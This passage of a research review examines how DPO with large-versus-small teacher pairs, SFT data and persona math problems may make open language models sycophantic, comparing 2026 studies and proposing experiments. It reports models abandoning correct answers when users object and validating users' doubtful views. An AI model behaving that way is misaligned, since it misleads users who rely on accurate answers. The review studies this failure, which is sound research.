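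The logarithm follows from the DPO loss. When one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio between the first model's probability of writing a given response and the second's. For a response that gives in to the user, this is roughly the log of the ratio between the rates at which the first and second models give in.

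The large Qwen model abandoned 13.6 percent of its right answers and the small one 0.6 percent, a 22.5-fold difference when calculated from the unrounded rates. The log-ratio is ln 22.5 ≈ 3.11, and reversing the pair makes it −3.11. Two equally sycophantic teachers would have a log-ratio of zero. A pair with a log-ratio halfway between zero and 3.11, about 1.56, would differ 4.7-fold rather than 11-fold.

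The absolute rates matter less than one might expect. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 44.9 percent of its right answers, over three times as many as the large Qwen model. But when the student was trained with Llama 3.1 8B's responses as the chosen ones and a 1-billion-parameter Llama's as the rejected ones, it abandoned only 22.2 percent. The small Llama's own rate was 24.2 percent, so the larger Llama's rate was less than twice as high.

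In most pairs, the more sycophantic teacher is also the larger one, so the student could be learning something else that comes with size. Two pairs don't follow this pattern, but they support opposite conclusions.

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Teachers' sycophancy rates | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |
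| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |

With the Qwen models, the student became more sycophantic when the chosen teacher was larger, although that teacher was slightly less sycophantic than the other. With the OLMo 2 models, the student became more sycophantic when the chosen teacher was the more sycophantic one, although that teacher was smaller. The Qwen contrast is larger. The error bars cover only the test questions, not variation between training runs, so neither pair is conclusive. Even so, the correlation alone doesn't prove that the teacher passes on sycophancy itself to the student.

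#### No visible sycophancy in the pairs

SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate by 8.8 points, while DPO on the full dataset raised it by 19.1. Six other training methods that contrast chosen with rejected responses all raised it at least as much as DPO did. The contrast with a weaker model therefore seems to matter more than imitating the stronger one.

Yet the pairs themselves don't appear to reward sycophancy. Only 4 percent are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a factual point in just 11 pairs. Blank et al. had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each response endorsed what the user believed. Agreement was about equally rare in chosen responses (5.9 percent) and rejected ones (6.4 percent). When exactly one response in a pair endorsed the user's belief, it was the chosen one 10.6 percent of the time if the belief was false and 87.3 percent of the time if it was true.

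Those labels reward correcting the user. By the reasoning of Shapira and colleagues, training on them should have made the model less sycophantic, so the student must have learned to give in from something other than visible agreement. Perhaps it learned from the larger teacher to follow instructions more closely. Several of the objections are instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately", which a more obedient model would be more likely to follow. This explanation would also fit the Qwen pair in which size mattered more than sycophancy, but nobody has tested it.

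Blank et al. scored about 260,000 pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's activation-based method and removed the worst ones, up to 60,000, but sycophancy barely changed. Selecting delta-learning pairs with a system prompt about yielding to pressure didn't work either. With OLMo's training settings, a student trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random ones.

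They conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Their runs on random subsets of the Qwen pairs support this and also show why filtering had so little chance:

| Random Qwen pairs used for DPO | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

The dataset contains about 125,000 such pairs. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been among them, about 65,000 would have remained, enough to bring a student to almost 30 percent if the remaining pairs were typical. So the scores may have contained some information about which pairs mattered even though the filtering had no noticeable effect. Changing the teachers is a more promising fix than filtering the pairs they produce. Blank et al. suggest choosing teachers with similar sycophancy rates, for instance by having a judge select from a large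 pool of models.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is in place before any of this happens. They tested the published checkpoints of three open model families on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a right answer to a math or medical question after a rebuttal. A benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with an opinion the user stated, with 50 percent as the neutral point. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in answers to requests for advice, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

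Each cell gives the scores of the base model, the SFT model and the preference-trained model, in percent.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9 / 53.4 / 48.0 | 78.4 / 60.5 / 63.8 | 59.0 / 50.9 / 45.1 |
| Stated opinions | 71.4 / 91.8 / 91.8 | 71.6 / 79.6 / 81.8 | 72.1 / 84.8 / 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2 / 76.6 / 74.2 | 52.9 / 83.9 / 87.9 | 47.5 / 74.5 / 73.7 |

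In all nine comparisons, the SFT model scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. The big increases in social sycophancy came before preference training. When users made open-ended requests for advice, Tülu 3 emotionally validated them in 30 percent of its answers before SFT and 65 percent afterward. Human-written answers did so 19 percent of the time.

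The 92 percent figure slightly understates the effect of preference training. It is based on Tülu 3's score on stated opinions, where a model that ignored the user's views would score 50. Measured from 50, the SFT model already had 34.8 of the final model's 42.0 points, or 83 percent.

DPO raised OLMo 3's overall ELEPHANT score by only 4 points, but this average also hides some larger changes. When users described a conflict in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, DPO made the model warmer toward them but also more likely to challenge their account. The share of answers that validated these users rose from 74 to 88 percent, while the share that accepted their framing of the conflict fell from 88 to 71 percent.

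#### Which demonstrations might be responsible

To find the data behind the sycophancy, Yang and colleagues computed a direction in each finished model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. They then measured how far the training examples lay along it. On average, SFT and preference examples scored about the same, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

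In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, a set of model-written grade-school math problems built around invented personas scored highest for sycophancy. In one, a cattle farmer named Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cows. The answer isn't obviously flattering. High-scoring examples tended to mention named people and use cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", whereas low-scoring ones were drier. If these datasets do teach sycophancy, the likely cause is the content the prompts introduce, much of which would remain if a different person or model wrote the answers.

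It is still very uncertain whether the persona data makes models more sycophantic. The researchers built the sycophancy direction from short biographies of named people with opinions, so text about named people could score high just because it resembles those biographies. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations raised its sycophancy only from 27.2 to 28.0 on a 100-point scale, although the effect was much larger in the other two models. Two other sets of persona math problems in Tülu 3 scored slightly below average. Nobody has retrained a model without the persona data, and a fair test would compare that model with one trained without an equal number of ordinary math problems.

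### Two results for the same model

Both 2026 studies tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints. Sycophancy more than doubled at the DPO stage in one study and hardly changed in the other. The results differ mainly because the user says different things when objecting.

SycEval's rebuttals always suggest a different answer, sometimes with an invented expert or a fake citation, while the 11 objections that Blank et al. used for their main results never do. Blank et al. also tested six objections that name a specific wrong option, which makes a direct comparison possible.

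| Test of OLMo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | SFT score as a share of DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection with no alternative answer (Blank et al.) | 12.5% | 31.6% | 40% |
| Objection that names a wrong answer (Blank et al.) | 97.5% | 96.7% | 101% |
| Rebuttal that names a wrong answer (Yang et al., SycEval) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 95% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the SFT model already accepts a wrong answer from the user nearly every time, so DPO has little room to make this worse. When the user only objects, the SFT model usually keeps its answer, but DPO makes it much less likely to do so. The two studies' findings about OLMo 3 are compatible because they measured different behaviors, one mostly present after SFT and the other mostly learned during DPO.

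The tests differ in other ways too. Half of SycEval's rebuttals come before the question, so they are closer to misleading hints than to pushback. Its pool of initially correct answers also changes between checkpoints, whereas Blank et al. used the same easy questions throughout. Both studies found that DPO on Tülu 3's own preference data made the model less likely to abandon a right answer.

A further test would be easy to run on SmolLM3's published checkpoints. Part of SmolLM3's preference data pairs the same large and small Qwen models as OLMo 3's, yet its SycEval score fell from 53.4 to 48.0 percent during preference training. The test would use the 11 objections that don't offer an alternative answer. If the rate rises as it did in OLMo 3, the teachers' effect extends to another model family. If it doesn't, something about OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, or about their training, must also be involved.

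### Where human preferences could still enter

Sycophancy in an SFT model could still come from human labels. Much of the SFT data in these recipes came from GPT-4o and other models whose developers had already trained them on preferences. If people's labels made those models agreeable, a student model trained on their answers could become agreeable too, as students picked up their teachers' opinions in experiments by Liu and colleagues. Yang et al. acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

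They did score human-written replies from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which fell well below both the SFT and the preference data along the sycophancy direction in all three families. This is consistent with sycophancy coming from model writers, but Reddit replies also differ from assistant answers in style. Comparing preferred with rejected Reddit replies is fairer, because both are human-written. The replies that Reddit voters preferred scored 0.006 to 0.010 units higher along the sycophancy direction than the ones they rejected. In the three preference datasets, where models made most of the labels, the gap was 0.020 to 0.025. The responses also differ between these datasets, so this only hints that human votes favor sycophancy less than model labels do.

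### A swap that would decide

The most informative experiment would vary who writes the demonstrations while keeping the base model and SFT prompts the same. It would train one student on answers written by people, one on answers from a teacher model that has had no preference training, and one on answers from the same teacher after training on human preference labels. The demonstrations used to train the teacher must be written by people, because demonstrations from another model could pass on preferences from that model's earlier training.

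If all three students are equally sycophantic, the sycophancy comes from pretraining or from the prompts. If only the student of the preference-trained teacher is more sycophantic, that would show that the human labels used to train its teacher caused the difference. If both teachers' students are equally sycophantic and the student of the human writers is less so, the sycophancy comes from the model-written answers, for some reason other than preference labels. Human answers disturb a model more than model-written ones do, so the experiment also needs the control described earlier, in which a model rewords the human answers without changing what they claim or concede.

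A second swap would show whether DPO passes on the teachers' sycophancy or something else that comes with their size. Researchers could train two versions of one large teacher that score equally on ordinary benchmarks but differ in whether they give in to objections. Each version would write the chosen responses to the same prompts, and the same small model would write the rejected ones. If the models trained on their responses give in equally often, matching teachers by sycophancy rate won't solve the problem. Both experiments should test objections with and without a suggested answer, because on OLMo 3 DPO appeared to matter for only one of the two.
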